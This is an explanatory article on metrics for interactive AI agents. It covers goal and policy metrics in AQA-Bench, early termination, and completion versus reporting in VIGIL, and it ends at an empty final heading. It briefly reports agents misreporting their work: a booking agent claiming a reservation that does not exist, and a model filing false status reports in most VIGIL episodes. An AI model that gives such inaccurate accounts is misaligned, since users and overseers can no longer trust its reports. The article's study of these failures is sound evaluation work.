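# Goal metrics and policy metrics in evaluating interactive agents: error accumulation, invalid outputs and early termination

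## Scoring an agent that acts in steps

An interactive agent works on a task through a series of actions and sees the effect of each action before it chooses the next. A goal metric measures how close the agent's result is to the target, whatever route the agent took. A policy metric measures how efficiently the agent approaches the target, where "policy" means the agent's way of choosing actions. Both terms come from *AQA-Bench* (Yang, Zhao and Xie, 2024), a benchmark that tests large language models on small search problems. In its tests, weak models sometimes scored well on the policy metric because an invalid reply had ended their runs early.

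### Agents, steps and episodes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the field that studies how programs learn from rewards by trial and error. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on that field, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. In each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new situation that depends partly on that action. Steps have no fixed length in time. For an agent that browses the web, a step may be a click and the page that loads, and in a guessing game it is a guess and the answer "higher" or "lower".

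The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice. Sutton and Barto assign anything the agent cannot change at will to the environment, so a robot's motors and the calculation of its reward both fall outside the agent. By that rule, the code that reads a language model's reply and checks whether it contains a legal move is also part of the environment. The AI company Anthropic draws the line further out. Its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* evaluates the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. The difference matters when a run fails on a formatting error, because the fault may lie with the model or with the software around it.

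An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the first observation to whatever ends the run. The environment then resets, so one episode does not affect the next. Episodes vary in length, even for the same agent on similar tasks. Practitioners often use other terms. Anthropic, for example, calls an attempt at a task a trial, the full record of it a transcript, and the final state of the environment the outcome. The outcome can differ from the agent's own account. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

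Evaluators set a step budget, the largest number of steps they allow in an episode, because some episodes might otherwise never end. In textbook examples an episode usually ends by itself, when the game is over or the robot has left the maze, but a language model that has lost track of a maze may walk back and forth between two rooms indefinitely, and every step costs money. The choice of budget can change the result. In a number-guessing game, an agent that needs seven guesses fails with a budget of six and passes with a budget of eight. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists stopping rules among the things designers of an interactive test should specify, along with the starting conditions and the allowed actions.

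Xuan and colleagues also give a useful test of whether an evaluation is interactive. What the system meets next must depend at least partly on what it did before, and that dependence must matter for the judgement. A long dialogue fails this test if its later questions are all fixed in advance, while a short task with a single tool call can pass if the result changes what the agent sees or how the evaluator scores it. This matters for scoring because an early error in an interactive task may change every step that follows, whereas a wrong first answer in a quiz of twenty separate questions leaves the other nineteen unchanged.

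### Why one number is not enough

The most common score for an agent is the success rate, the share of tasks it completes. ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* treats success or task completion as the primary metric, and lists the number of steps, the delay and the cost as measures of efficiency. Success rate alone does not, for example, distinguish an agent that finds a hidden number on its fourth guess from one that finds it on its twentieth.

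Counting steps alone is worse because it doesn't show whether the agent reached its goal. In a maze example from Sutton and Barto, the agent receives a reward of −1 for every time step before it escapes, which encourages it to get out quickly. If every episode ends in an escape, a total of −6 means the agent escaped after six steps. But if an evaluator can also stop a run after six steps, an agent that is still in the maze can get the same total.

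Adding a bonus for escaping, say 10 points, separates the two runs (the escape now scores 4 and the failure −6). But an agent that takes 16 steps to escape also scores −6, so the score alone cannot distinguish a slow success from a short failure. A larger bonus moves the point at which the two coincide, and with a limit on steps, a large enough bonus places every success above every failure. In choosing the size of the bonus, however, the evaluator decides how much speed matters compared with success before anyone has looked at the runs.

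The same mixing can be less obvious. Anthropic sketches a test for a customer-support agent. The test checks whether the ticket is resolved and whether the conversation takes at most ten turns. If the agent has to pass every check, giving a refund on the eleventh turn counts as a failure, just like never giving one. The sketch also logs turns and tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) separately, so an evaluator could still tell the two cases apart.

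Xuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators report final success separately from measures of how the agent got there, such as cost and recovery from mistakes. They accept a single combined score for ranking systems if the separate figures appear next to it. Many of the interactive benchmarks they survey record every step of a run but score only how it ended. The final state is enough to support a claim about completion, but a claim about efficiency also requires the steps.

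### The tasks in AQA-Bench

AQA-Bench uses both goal metrics and policy metrics, and its tasks are simple enough that a reader can follow a run by hand. Each of its three base environments is built around a classic search algorithm.

In GuessNum the model has to find a hidden number, and after each guess it is told only whether the number is higher or lower. The best method is binary search, which guesses the middle of the remaining range and discards the half that the answer rules out. The encyclopedia article *Binary search algorithm* describes the usual version, which looks for a value in a sorted list in the same way. In the other two environments the model has to visit every node of a graph, where nodes are points joined by links. The graphs contain no loops, so they look like trees. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, then backs up to the last node that has an unvisited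 neighbour. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the starting node, then their neighbours, and so on outwards.

The model never sees the whole problem. In the graph environments, it learns which links leave a node only when it reaches that node, so it has to remember where it has been and plan with what it has found so far. The benchmark is interactive in Xuan and colleagues' sense because the information the model gets depends on which node it moves to.

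Each base environment also has a story version. In Coin, the player must guess the number of gold coins in a chest guarded by an old witch in a hidden temple. CaveDFS and CaveBFS replace the graph with underground caves and tunnels, explored by one person or a team that can split up. The base prompts for the two graph tasks name the algorithm and describe how it works, but the story versions name none, so the model has to work out which method fits. Yang and colleagues added the story versions to test whether models could ignore irrelevant detail and find the underlying algorithmic problem.

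The prompts also set conditions that affect the scores. In GuessNum, the model may reply only with a whole number in the given range, and the prompt asks it to use as few tries as it can. The base prompts for the two graph tasks ask for the number of the next node and tell the model not to explain its answer, so a model that explains breaks the format even if its explanation is correct. None of these prompts mentions the step budget.

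Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark at two levels of difficulty:

| Setting | Easy mode | Hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the hidden number | 32 to 32,800 | 32 to about 33 million |
| Nodes in the depth-first graphs | 8 | 13 |
| Nodes in the breadth-first graphs | 15 | 25 |
| Steps the best method needs at worst | about 15 | about 25 |
| Step budget | 20 | 30 |

The different sizes make the tasks about equally long. Binary search halves the range with each guess, and 15 halvings reduce some 32,800 numbers to one. A depth-first walk must backtrack from every dead end, so 8 nodes can take 13 moves. In the breadth-first task, the model can name any node next to one it has already visited without walking back, so 15 nodes take 14 moves. In both modes the budget leaves at least about five spare steps, so a model can make a few mistakes and still finish.

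Yang and colleagues generated 400 test cases for each base environment in easy mode and 1,500 for each environment in hard mode, then averaged the scores over these cases. The graph generator can produce many more (over a million depth-first cases in easy mode), so they checked how much the choice of cases mattered by generating three more sets of the same size and running two small models on all four. One of these models, Llama2-7B-chat, left an average of 59.8% of the nodes in the depth-first graphs unvisited, and every set was within two percentage points of that average. GPT-4-Turbo left 3% unvisited. A set of 400 cases is enough to show a difference that large, but two models about a point apart would be hard to tell apart.

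The models date from 2023 and early 2024. They include open models such as Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and the first DeepSeek models, and the closed models GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-Pro. Their scores don't show what current systems can do. The abstract of the 2024 version counts 12 models, although its tables list 13. The version of *AQA-Bench* that Yang, Zhao and Xie (2025) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* covers 14 models and adds the finding that much of the gap between weak and strong models comes from the weak ones' failure to start well. Larger tests have followed, including *MTR-Bench* by Li, Bao and colleagues, which has 40 tasks with 3,600 instances, all requiring several turns with an environment. The scoring problem that Yang and colleagues ran into can arise with models of any age, wherever a run can end before the agent has solved the task and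 the evaluator adds up a measure over the steps.

### Three runs of a guessing game

A small version of GuessNum shows the problem. The hidden number is 11, the range is 1 to 16, and the step budget is six. After each wrong guess, the agent is told whether the hidden number is higher or lower. Binary search needs at most five guesses here, so the budget is enough, with one to spare.

| Agent | Replies | Feedback | End of the run |
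|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 12, 10, 11 | higher, lower, higher, correct | A finds the number on step 4 |
| B | 10, then a sentence | higher, then none | B's second reply is invalid |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | higher, all six times | The step budget runs out |

Agent A uses binary search, starting in the middle of the range and halving what is left with each guess. Agent B happens to open with 10, one below the target, and is told "higher". It then writes a sentence where the game requires a number, so the environment cannot process the reply and the evaluator ends the run. Agent C counts upwards from 1. Its replies are all valid, and with a larger budget it would reach 11 on its eleventh guess, but the evaluator stops it after six guesses.

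A seems to rank first because it is the only agent that found the number. Second place is harder to decide. B came within one of the target and C only within five, but B made its single valid guess before it had any feedback, so its closeness is luck and shows almost nothing about how B searches. C's six guesses clearly show its method, which is a poor one. Judged only on the length of the run, B would rank first because its run was the shortest.

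## Goal metrics: how close the result is

Goal metrics score the result regardless of how the agent reached it. Some record only success or failure, while others measure the remaining distance to the target or count the subgoals the agent reached.

### Success, distance and subgoals

The success rate counts each episode as 1 or 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also defines a graded version, which averages scores between 0 and 1.

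Even a plain success score depends on how close the agent must get to the goal. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) describes Room-to-Room, a test in which an agent follows written directions through a building and succeeds if it ends less than 3 metres from the goal. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) tests agents that search for objects. It raises the limit from the original evaluator's 0.1 metres to 1 metre, so an agent that stops half a metre away counts as successful instead of failing.

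The final distance to the target shows how close an agent came even when it failed, which a pass/fail score does not. *ADAPT* (2026), on robots that navigate unlit industrial sites, reports this distance, measured in a straight line. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, advise against straight-line distance because a robot can be right beside its target with a wall in between. They recommend the length of the shortest path the robot could take.

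The final distance also depends on where the agent starts. A robot that starts 5 metres from the target and never moves ends up nearer than one that starts 20 metres away and stops 6 metres from it. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) records the starting distance minus the final distance, which gives the first robot 0 metres and the second 14.

Many tasks have no natural measure of distance to the goal, so evaluators count completed subgoals instead. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for household chores, games, websites and office tools. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, an agent has to open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge completes one of these four subgoals, which raises the agent's progress rate from 0 to 0.25. When the evaluator can compare the current state directly with the target, as in a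 puzzle with blocks, the progress rate measures how closely they match.

Ma and colleagues argue that success rates are not informative enough on hard tasks, where most models score near zero. An agent that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that barely started. The progress rate distinguishes these two agents, but it gives every subgoal equal weight, so opening a fridge door counts as much as cleaning an egg. It also requires a fixed list of subgoals, and Ma and colleagues had to edit about 5% of the problems so that each had a single sequence of subgoals.

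Later work uses similar scores. *CirrusBench* (2026), which tests agents on cloud-service support, reports the share of subtasks an agent resolves. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge each subgoal, and can convert the share achieved into success or failure with a threshold. At a threshold of 1, only full completion counts as success, but a threshold of 0.75 would pass an agent that cleaned the egg and left it in the sink.

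Marking each action as good or bad cannot replace any of these scores, because the share of good actions can rise while the success rate falls. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model walk through a grid to a goal square. When they placed a useless key on one of two equally short routes, the share of optimal moves rose slightly, from 74.3% to 76.0%, but the success rate fell slightly, from 75.5% to 71.4%.

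### The goal metrics of AQA-Bench

Yang and colleagues use a graded distance for the guessing game and a share for the graph tasks. In both, 0 is the best score. For GuessNum, the goal metric is the smallest error of any guess, scaled by the size of the range:

Err_min = min |guess − target| / (H − L + 1)

H and L are the highest and lowest numbers in the range, and the minimum runs over all the guesses in an episode. In the three runs of the guessing game, the range has 16 numbers. Agent A found the number, 11, and scores 0. Agent B's only guess was 10, one away, so B scores 1/16. Agent C's closest guess was 6, five away, so C scores 5/16.

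The equation in *AQA-Bench* has "max" where this one has "min", but the results show that "min" is meant. GPT-4-Turbo has an Err_min of 0.00, while its errors over an episode add up to 0.50 on average. An episode has at most 20 guesses, so the largest error must average at least 0.025, which would not round to 0.00.

For the graph tasks, the goal metric is the share of nodes the model has left unvisited:

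G_min = 1 − (nodes visited) / (nodes in the graph)

A model that has visited six of eight nodes scores 0.25, and one that has visited them all scores 0.

A player who guesses the middle of the range once and stops is a useful baseline for Err_min. If the targets are spread evenly across the range, that guess misses by a quarter of the range on average, for a score of 0.25. In easy mode, Llama2-7B-chat scored 0.26 and Vicuna-7B scored 0.46, so neither beat the baseline, even though both could make up to 20 guesses with feedback.

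The formula is undefined for an episode with no valid guesses. DeepSeek-MoE-16B averaged 1.00, which is higher than valid guesses could produce, so the evaluator apparently assigns such episodes the worst score.

### The best answer and the last answer

Yang and colleagues describe the goal metric as the closeness of the model's "final output", but Err_min uses the best guess of the episode. The final and best results are the same in the graph tasks, because a node stays visited and coverage never falls. They are also the same for agents A, B and C, whose last valid guesses were their best.

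A fourth agent, D, guesses 12, is told "lower", and then tries 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which uses up its step budget. Its best guess is one away from the target and its last is five away. D therefore ties with B at 1/16 if the metric uses the best guess, and with C at 5/16 if it uses the last. The choice affects only failed episodes here, since a correct guess ends the game and scores 0.

Research on robot navigation often reports both a success rate and an oracle success rate. The success rate counts episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. The oracle success rate, as *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* (2020) defines it, counts episodes in which any point on the agent's path lies within 3 metres of the goal. The name refers to an imaginary oracle that knows where the goal is and stops the agent at the right moment. If a robot sent to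 a sofa passes right by it but stops too far away in the hallway, the episode counts towards the oracle success rate but not the success rate.

The gap between success rate and oracle success rate can be large. Zhao, Qi and Wu (2023) found differences of up to 9% across four navigation methods and two benchmarks in *Mind the Gap*. For a recent model, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) reports a success rate of 57.9% and an oracle success rate of 66.4% on a version of Room-to-Room. The agent therefore finished too far from the goal in about one in eight of the episodes in which it had come close enough to succeed.

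Anderson and colleagues recommend judging the agent where it declares itself done, even if it was closer to the goal earlier in the episode. They believe an agent must recognize that it has reached the goal, not just get there by chance. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) follows this rule. An episode is complete only when the agent issues an explicit stop action, and success depends only on the final position. GuessNum doesn't need this rule because the environment tells the agent when a guess is correct.

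A best-so-far score cannot get worse with more steps. A robot that wanders through every room will probably pass the target, and if an agent guesses a number at random enough times, one guess is likely to be close. An agent that stops early usually does badly on Err_min because it has had fewer chances to come close.

Best-so-far scoring also ignores damage the agent does afterwards. The progress rate in *AgentBoard* is the highest match reached, so an agent that builds most of a tower of blocks and then takes it apart keeps its score. When tracking progress over a conversation, Chong and colleagues assume that an agent cannot undo a completed milestone. This assumption is reasonable for a question the agent has answered, but wrong for a flight it books and later cancels.

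### When a near miss is worth nothing

A score that rewards closeness makes little sense for a password, because one wrong character makes it fail. Coin, the story version of the guessing game, is similar because the witch pays out only for the exact number of coins. Yet the benchmark also scores Coin with Err_min.

The average of such a score may not show whether the model ever succeeded. Llama2-13B-chat has an Err_min of 0.01 in the easy version of GuessNum, meaning it missed by about 330 on average. It may have found the number in most episodes and missed badly in a few, or it may have missed by a few hundred every time. In hard mode, where the range covers about 33 million numbers, an average miss of 160,000 still rounds to 0.00. Reporting the share of exact hits next to Err_min would show how often the model found the number.

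Closeness is also a poor guide to what the agent has learned. Agent B's guess of 10 and agent D's guess of 12 are both one away from 11, but B is told "higher" and has six possible numbers left, from 11 to 16, while D is told "lower" and has eleven left, from 1 to 11.

Evaluators can also give full credit for a near miss by accident. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question from WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53, and the language model grading the reply marked it correct. Exact text matching would have caught this error, but it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

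In other tasks, a near miss is almost as good as a hit. A robot that stops 1.5 metres from a fridge, with the fridge in plain view, has more or less found it. *Embodied Agents Take Control* therefore keeps its original score, which measures whether the agent got within 1 metre of the target, and adds a second for whether the agent found it. The second score also accepts stops beyond 1 metre if the target was visible in one of the last three images. A separate AI model screened 953 stops and classified the target as visible in 699, though no human checked these classifications.

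### A finished task that the agent never reports

Outside games, an agent often has to notice for itself that it has succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test that scores this ability separately. The agent moves through a simulated house and sees one first-person image per step. It may have to find an object, open a fridge or move something to another place. The environment never confirms that an action worked. To finish, the agent must report a status such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off".

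Each episode gets two scores. World completion is 1 if the goal condition holds in the simulated house. Benchmark success also requires a report that matches the true state of the house. If the step budget runs out before the agent reports, benchmark success is 0, even if the fridge is open as requested.

Chen and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes, with 125 episodes for each of eight kinds of task. Four of the models show how far the two scores can diverge:

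| Model | World completion | Benchmark success | Completed episodes without a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 4 of 577 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 17 of 404 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 201 of 399 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 15 of 252 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same number of tasks, but their benchmark success rates differ by 19.7 percentage points. InternVL3.5-38B filed no report in half of the episodes it completed, and most of its actions after reaching the goal were movements through the house. Models that reported correctly did so, on average, within two steps of reaching the goal.

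A small difference between the scores does not mean that a model's reports are reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 loses only 4.1 points, but it filed false reports in 69.9% of all episodes. The loss is small because the model completed few tasks that it could then fail to report.

Chen and colleagues also rescored the same runs as if every one had ended with the report "success". InternVL3.5-38B's score rose from 17.4% to 29.1%, because this filled in its missing reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, because of the episodes where the agent must report whether an object is open or closed, or on or off, and "success" is never the right answer.

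In those episodes the result that matters is the agent's report, but world completion requires little more than having the object in view. One small model, RoboBrain2.5-4B, scored 94.4% on world completion there but 0% on benchmark success, because it never used the required labels. For opening a fridge, world completion is a sensible goal metric if the user only needs the fridge open, but benchmark success is better if someone is waiting for the robot to say it has finished.

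VIGIL also mixes best-so-far and final scoring. When the task is to find a hidden object, the agent gets credit if the object comes into view at any point, even if the agent then turns away. For most other tasks, only the final state counts.

### When the right outcome is no change

Some tasks are complete only if the agent leaves everything as it was. In the τ-bench benchmark, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under company rules. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, for example, the agent should look up the booking and refuse, and the evaluator checks that the database has not changed. Only some tasks also require particular text in the reply.

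Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that does nothing and returns immediately. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where a working agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Another trivial agent, which printed all the data it could access, passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, because it also satisfied some checks for required text. Repeating the test does not expose the do-nothing agent, since it passes the same tasks every time.

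A goal metric detects early termination only if the starting state differs from the target state. This is true in AQA-Bench, where an episode starts with no guesses or an unexplored graph. It is not true in τ-bench when the agent should refuse a request, because an agent that stops at its first step leaves the database in the same state as one that checks the rules and refuses.

Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting a trivial agent's score alongside the real ones. This would have shown that an agent can score 38% on the airline tasks without any skill. An evaluator can also score more than the final state. The subgoals that Chong and colleagues use can include tool calls and replies, so a refund task could require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer that the refund is refused. In navigation, a robot that never moves will fail if it starts far enough from the target. *Answering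 Without Arriving* counts a stop within 1.5 metres of the target as a success and starts the robot at least 4.5 metres away, or 2.25 metres if the robot and target are in the same room.

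## Policy metrics: how efficiently the agent gets there

Policy metrics measure how efficiently an agent reaches its target. Some track the steps, distance, time or money it uses. Others add up the agent's remaining distance from the target at each step, or compare its choices with those of a reference algorithm.

### Steps, distance and money

The number of steps is the simplest policy metric, but evaluators can interpret it only if they know how many steps the task needs. Ten steps would be efficient for a spreadsheet task that takes a person thirteen, but not for a settings change that takes four. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) provides the fewest steps a person would need, worked out by hand, for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer. Evaluators can then divide the human step count by the agent's.

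Robot navigation uses the same idea with distance. Anderson and colleagues recommend a score called SPL, short for success weighted by path length:

SPL = average over all episodes of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

S is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.5. So does a robot that takes the shortest path in half the episodes and fails in the rest. SPL mixes a goal metric with a policy metric, and only the ratio ℓ/p measures efficiency. Anderson and colleagues wanted a single summary number but also encouraged researchers to report how the ratio is distributed. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still treats SPL as a key metric.

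A detour of one metre lowers the ratio to 0.67 on a two-metre route but only to 0.95 on a twenty-metre route, so *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing SPL across datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length. It also points out that turning on the spot does not lower SPL, because the robot covers no distance. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest path is often not the fastest. A robot that stays close to every corner may have to slow down and pivot, while one that takes wider turns keeps its speed and arrives earlier with a worse SPL.

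For agents built on language models, tokens and money may matter more than steps. *OpenGCUA* (2026) reports steps, output tokens, reasoning tokens (the output tokens the model uses for thinking) and the cost at each provider's published prices. *MyAG* (2026) measures the cost of running the model separately from the delay caused by acting in the environment. It also notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a protocol for measuring agents' efficiency.

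These measures can diverge because steps differ in how many tokens and how much time they take. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, *M-Plan* (2026) found that looking at product information used far more tokens than a simple click. Later steps also tend to use more tokens and time, because most computer-use agents send the model the full history of earlier steps each time. Abhyankar and colleagues found that late steps can take about three times as long as early ones. They also timed two agents creating a user account with access to a single folder. One agent finished in 50 steps and the other in 54, but the second took almost twice as long because it drafted several plans at every step and had another model choose between them.

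### The cumulative gap

Yang and colleagues wanted to know how fast a model closes in on the target, so they add up the remaining gap over all the steps of an episode. For the guessing game, the policy metric is

Err_sum = Σ |guess − target| / (H − L + 1)

and for the graph tasks it is

G_sum = Σ (1 − nodes visited so far / nodes in the graph)

Lower is better for both. The policy metric adds up all the terms, while the goal metric uses only one of them, the smallest for Err_min and the last for G_min.

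The four runs of the small guessing game, with a target of 11 and a range of 16 numbers, give these scores:

| Agent | Guesses | Distance from 11 | Err_min | Err_sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 12, 10, 11 | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 5/16 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 5/16 | 45/16 |
| D | 12, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 1/16 | 36/16 |

Agent B has the best Err_sum although it never found the number, because its sum has only one term. Err_sum adds the error of each guess, so agent D's five poor guesses raise its total even though its first guess was one away. If the evaluator instead added the best error so far at each turn, D would score 6/16. The choice makes no difference in the graph tasks, where coverage never falls.

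Even a perfect agent scores above 0 on Err_sum. If targets are spread evenly, the first guess of a binary search misses by a quarter of the range on average, the second by an eighth, the third by a sixteenth, and so on, for a total of about 0.50. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.50 in the easy version of GuessNum. A player who guessed the middle of the range 20 times in a row would score about 5, and Llama2-7B-chat did worse, with 7.71.

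The same series shows that Err_sum depends almost entirely on the first few guesses. The first contributes half of the total, and everything after the fifth contributes less than 0.02. If a model gets within 10 of the target in a range of some 32,800 numbers and then wastes five guesses at that distance, those guesses add about 0.0015, which disappears when the score is rounded to two decimals. A step count would show the waste. G_sum penalizes wasted moves more heavily, because in a graph of eight nodes each one adds at least 1/8 until the model reaches the last node.

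The best possible G_sum is also above 0, even for a model that visits every node. In the breadth-first task, a model that visits a new node with each move leaves 13 of the 15 nodes unvisited after its first move (it starts on one of them), then 12, and so on down to none. As fractions of the 15 nodes, these counts add up to 91/15, or 6.07. GPT-4-Turbo scored 6.08, so it wasted almost no moves.

### Following the reference algorithm

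The third policy metric in *AQA-Bench* measures adherence, the share of steps on which the model does what the reference algorithm would do:

ACC = K_follow / N

Higher values are better. Yang and colleagues first define K_follow as the number of steps on which the model follows the algorithm, and N as the total number of steps it takes. Just below the formula, however, they define K_follow as the number of steps before the first deviation. They also define K_total, which does not appear in the formula, as the number of steps on which the model follows the algorithm over the whole episode.

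These definitions can give different scores. Suppose an agent in the small guessing game guesses 8, 12, 9, 10 and 11. Binary search would have chosen 10 on the third step, so 9 is a deviation, but the last two guesses match what binary search would choose from the remaining numbers. Counting every step that follows the algorithm gives a score of 4/5, or 0.8. Counting only the steps before the first deviation gives 2/5, or 0.4. Dividing those two steps by K_total instead gives 2/4, or 0.5.

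The results suggest that counting stopped at the first deviation. Gemini-Pro has an ACC of 0.00 in GuessNum, although it usually got very close to the target. Near the end of a successful search, only one or two numbers are left, so even a careless player will make some of the same guesses as binary search. If those guesses counted, the average should be clearly above zero.

The scores in GuessNum also show that an agent can be efficient without following the algorithm:

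| Model | Err_min | Err_sum | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Gemini-Pro's cumulative gap to the target was about a quarter larger than that of binary search, yet its ACC is zero. The contrast is even clearer for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose Err_sum almost equals the 0.50 of a perfect binary search. A model that prefers round numbers would produce this pattern. The middle of the range from 32 to 32,800 is 16,416, and a first guess of 16,000 divides the range almost as well. That guess barely raises Err_sum, but it deviates from binary search on the first step, so ACC is 0 however well the model plays afterwards.

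In the breadth-first task, GPT-4-Turbo's G_sum was within 0.01 of the best possible score for a complete run, but its ACC was only 0.38. The model never has to walk back in this task, so visiting the nodes in depth-first order would give the same G_sum as visiting them in breadth-first order. The depth-first task does require walking back, so a poor order adds moves. GPT-4-Turbo's ACC in that task was 0.94.

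### When adherence is worth measuring

Adherence matters most when the procedure is part of the task. A bank may require its support agent to check a customer's identity before changing an address, and an agent that skips the check is faster but has done the job wrong. The base prompt for the breadth-first task includes an instruction to use breadth-first search, so GPT-4-Turbo's ACC of 0.38 means that it mostly failed to follow that instruction, even though it covered the graph efficiently. The GuessNum prompt sets only the goal of using as few tries as possible, so Gemini-Pro's ACC of 0.00 doesn't show that it failed to follow an instruction. Err_sum or the number of guesses is a better measure of performance on that goal.

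Adherence can also help show where an agent loses time. In one grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues left a key on the grid but removed the door it opened. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. Of the suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the useless key. A step count would have shown slightly longer runs but not the key's role in them.

The result depends on which moves the evaluator accepts as correct. Arghal and colleagues accept any move that lies on some shortest path from the agent's current square. An agent isn't penalised for taking either of two equally short routes, and after a mistake it can score again on its next move. Under this rule, adherence and efficiency are closely linked, because every move that doesn't bring the agent closer to the goal adds at least one step.

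A single recorded route is a much stricter reference. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) criticises testing web agents on saved copies of websites, because an agent there can only follow the route that a human annotator recorded. Recorded routes also go out of date. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark of this kind, 47% were invalid or had an outdated route. An agent that completed a task on the current version of such a site would get a low adherence score because the site had changed.

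### Cumulative and simple regret

The theory of multi-armed bandits similarly distinguishes the quality of a result from how efficiently one reaches it. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player faces several machines, or arms, with different, unknown average payouts. In each round, the player pulls one arm and sees a random reward.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) compares two ways to judge the player. Cumulative regret is the sum, over every pull, of the difference between the average payout of the best arm and that of the arm the player pulled. Simple regret is the same difference calculated only for the arm the player recommends after n rounds.

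Whether cumulative or simple regret is appropriate depends on who bears the consequences of the trials. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets an inferior treatment is harmed, so cumulative regret matters. A company that tests several skin cream formulas before selling one mainly cares whether it picks the best, which simple regret measures. In agent evaluation, cumulative regret corresponds fairly directly to the cumulative gap, and simple regret to a goal metric.

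One might expect a player with low cumulative regret to make good recommendations too, and up to a point this is true. If the player recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls, the expected simple regret is the expected cumulative regret divided by n. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that very low cumulative regret also has a price. Suppose a strategy guarantees, for any set of arms that pay either 0 or 1, that its expected cumulative regret after n rounds is at most a constant times some function ε(n). Take three or more arms with different chances of paying, none of them certain to pay. Then there is an order of the arms for which

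expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n))

Δ is the difference between the best arm and the second best, and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The right-hand side grows as ε(n) shrinks. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a shorter form, in which simple regret is at least e^(−C × cumulative regret), where C is a constant.

A player who wants low cumulative regret has to stop pulling arms that look bad, but the best arm may look bad after an unlucky start. An arm that pays half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of paying nothing in ten pulls. In a hundred pulls the chance is practically zero, but a player who avoids bad-looking arms will not pull it that many times. With the best strategies for cumulative regret, the total grows only as the logarithm of the number of pulls, n, and the bound on simple regret then falls as a power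 of n. If the player instead pulls all the arms equally often, simple regret falls exponentially, which is much faster in the long run.

The theorem applies to the long run. For small or moderate numbers of rounds, Bubeck and colleagues found that strategies designed for low cumulative regret could still give better recommendations than pulling each arm equally often. Agents with budgets of 20 or 30 steps may well be in that range.

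Err_min in AQA-Bench differs from a recommendation in two other ways. A player makes a recommendation without knowing which arm is best, whereas Err_min selects the best guess after the episode, using a target the agent never saw. Agent D scores 1/16 for its guess of 12, although it was told at once that 12 was wrong. By the end, D knew that the number was between 7 and 11. If asked for a recommendation, D could sensibly have named 9, which is two away from the target and would score 2/16. Err_min also never gets worse during an episode, whereas a player can switch from a good recommendation to a bad one.

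The answers in GuessNum are also exact. One "lower" permanently rules out every higher number, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a guess. The conflict that Bubeck and colleagues proved for random rewards therefore does not arise, and binary search both finds the number and keeps the cumulative gap small. Finally, the theorem compares the two regrets after the same number of rounds, while agents in AQA-Bench can stop at different times.

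### What counts as a step

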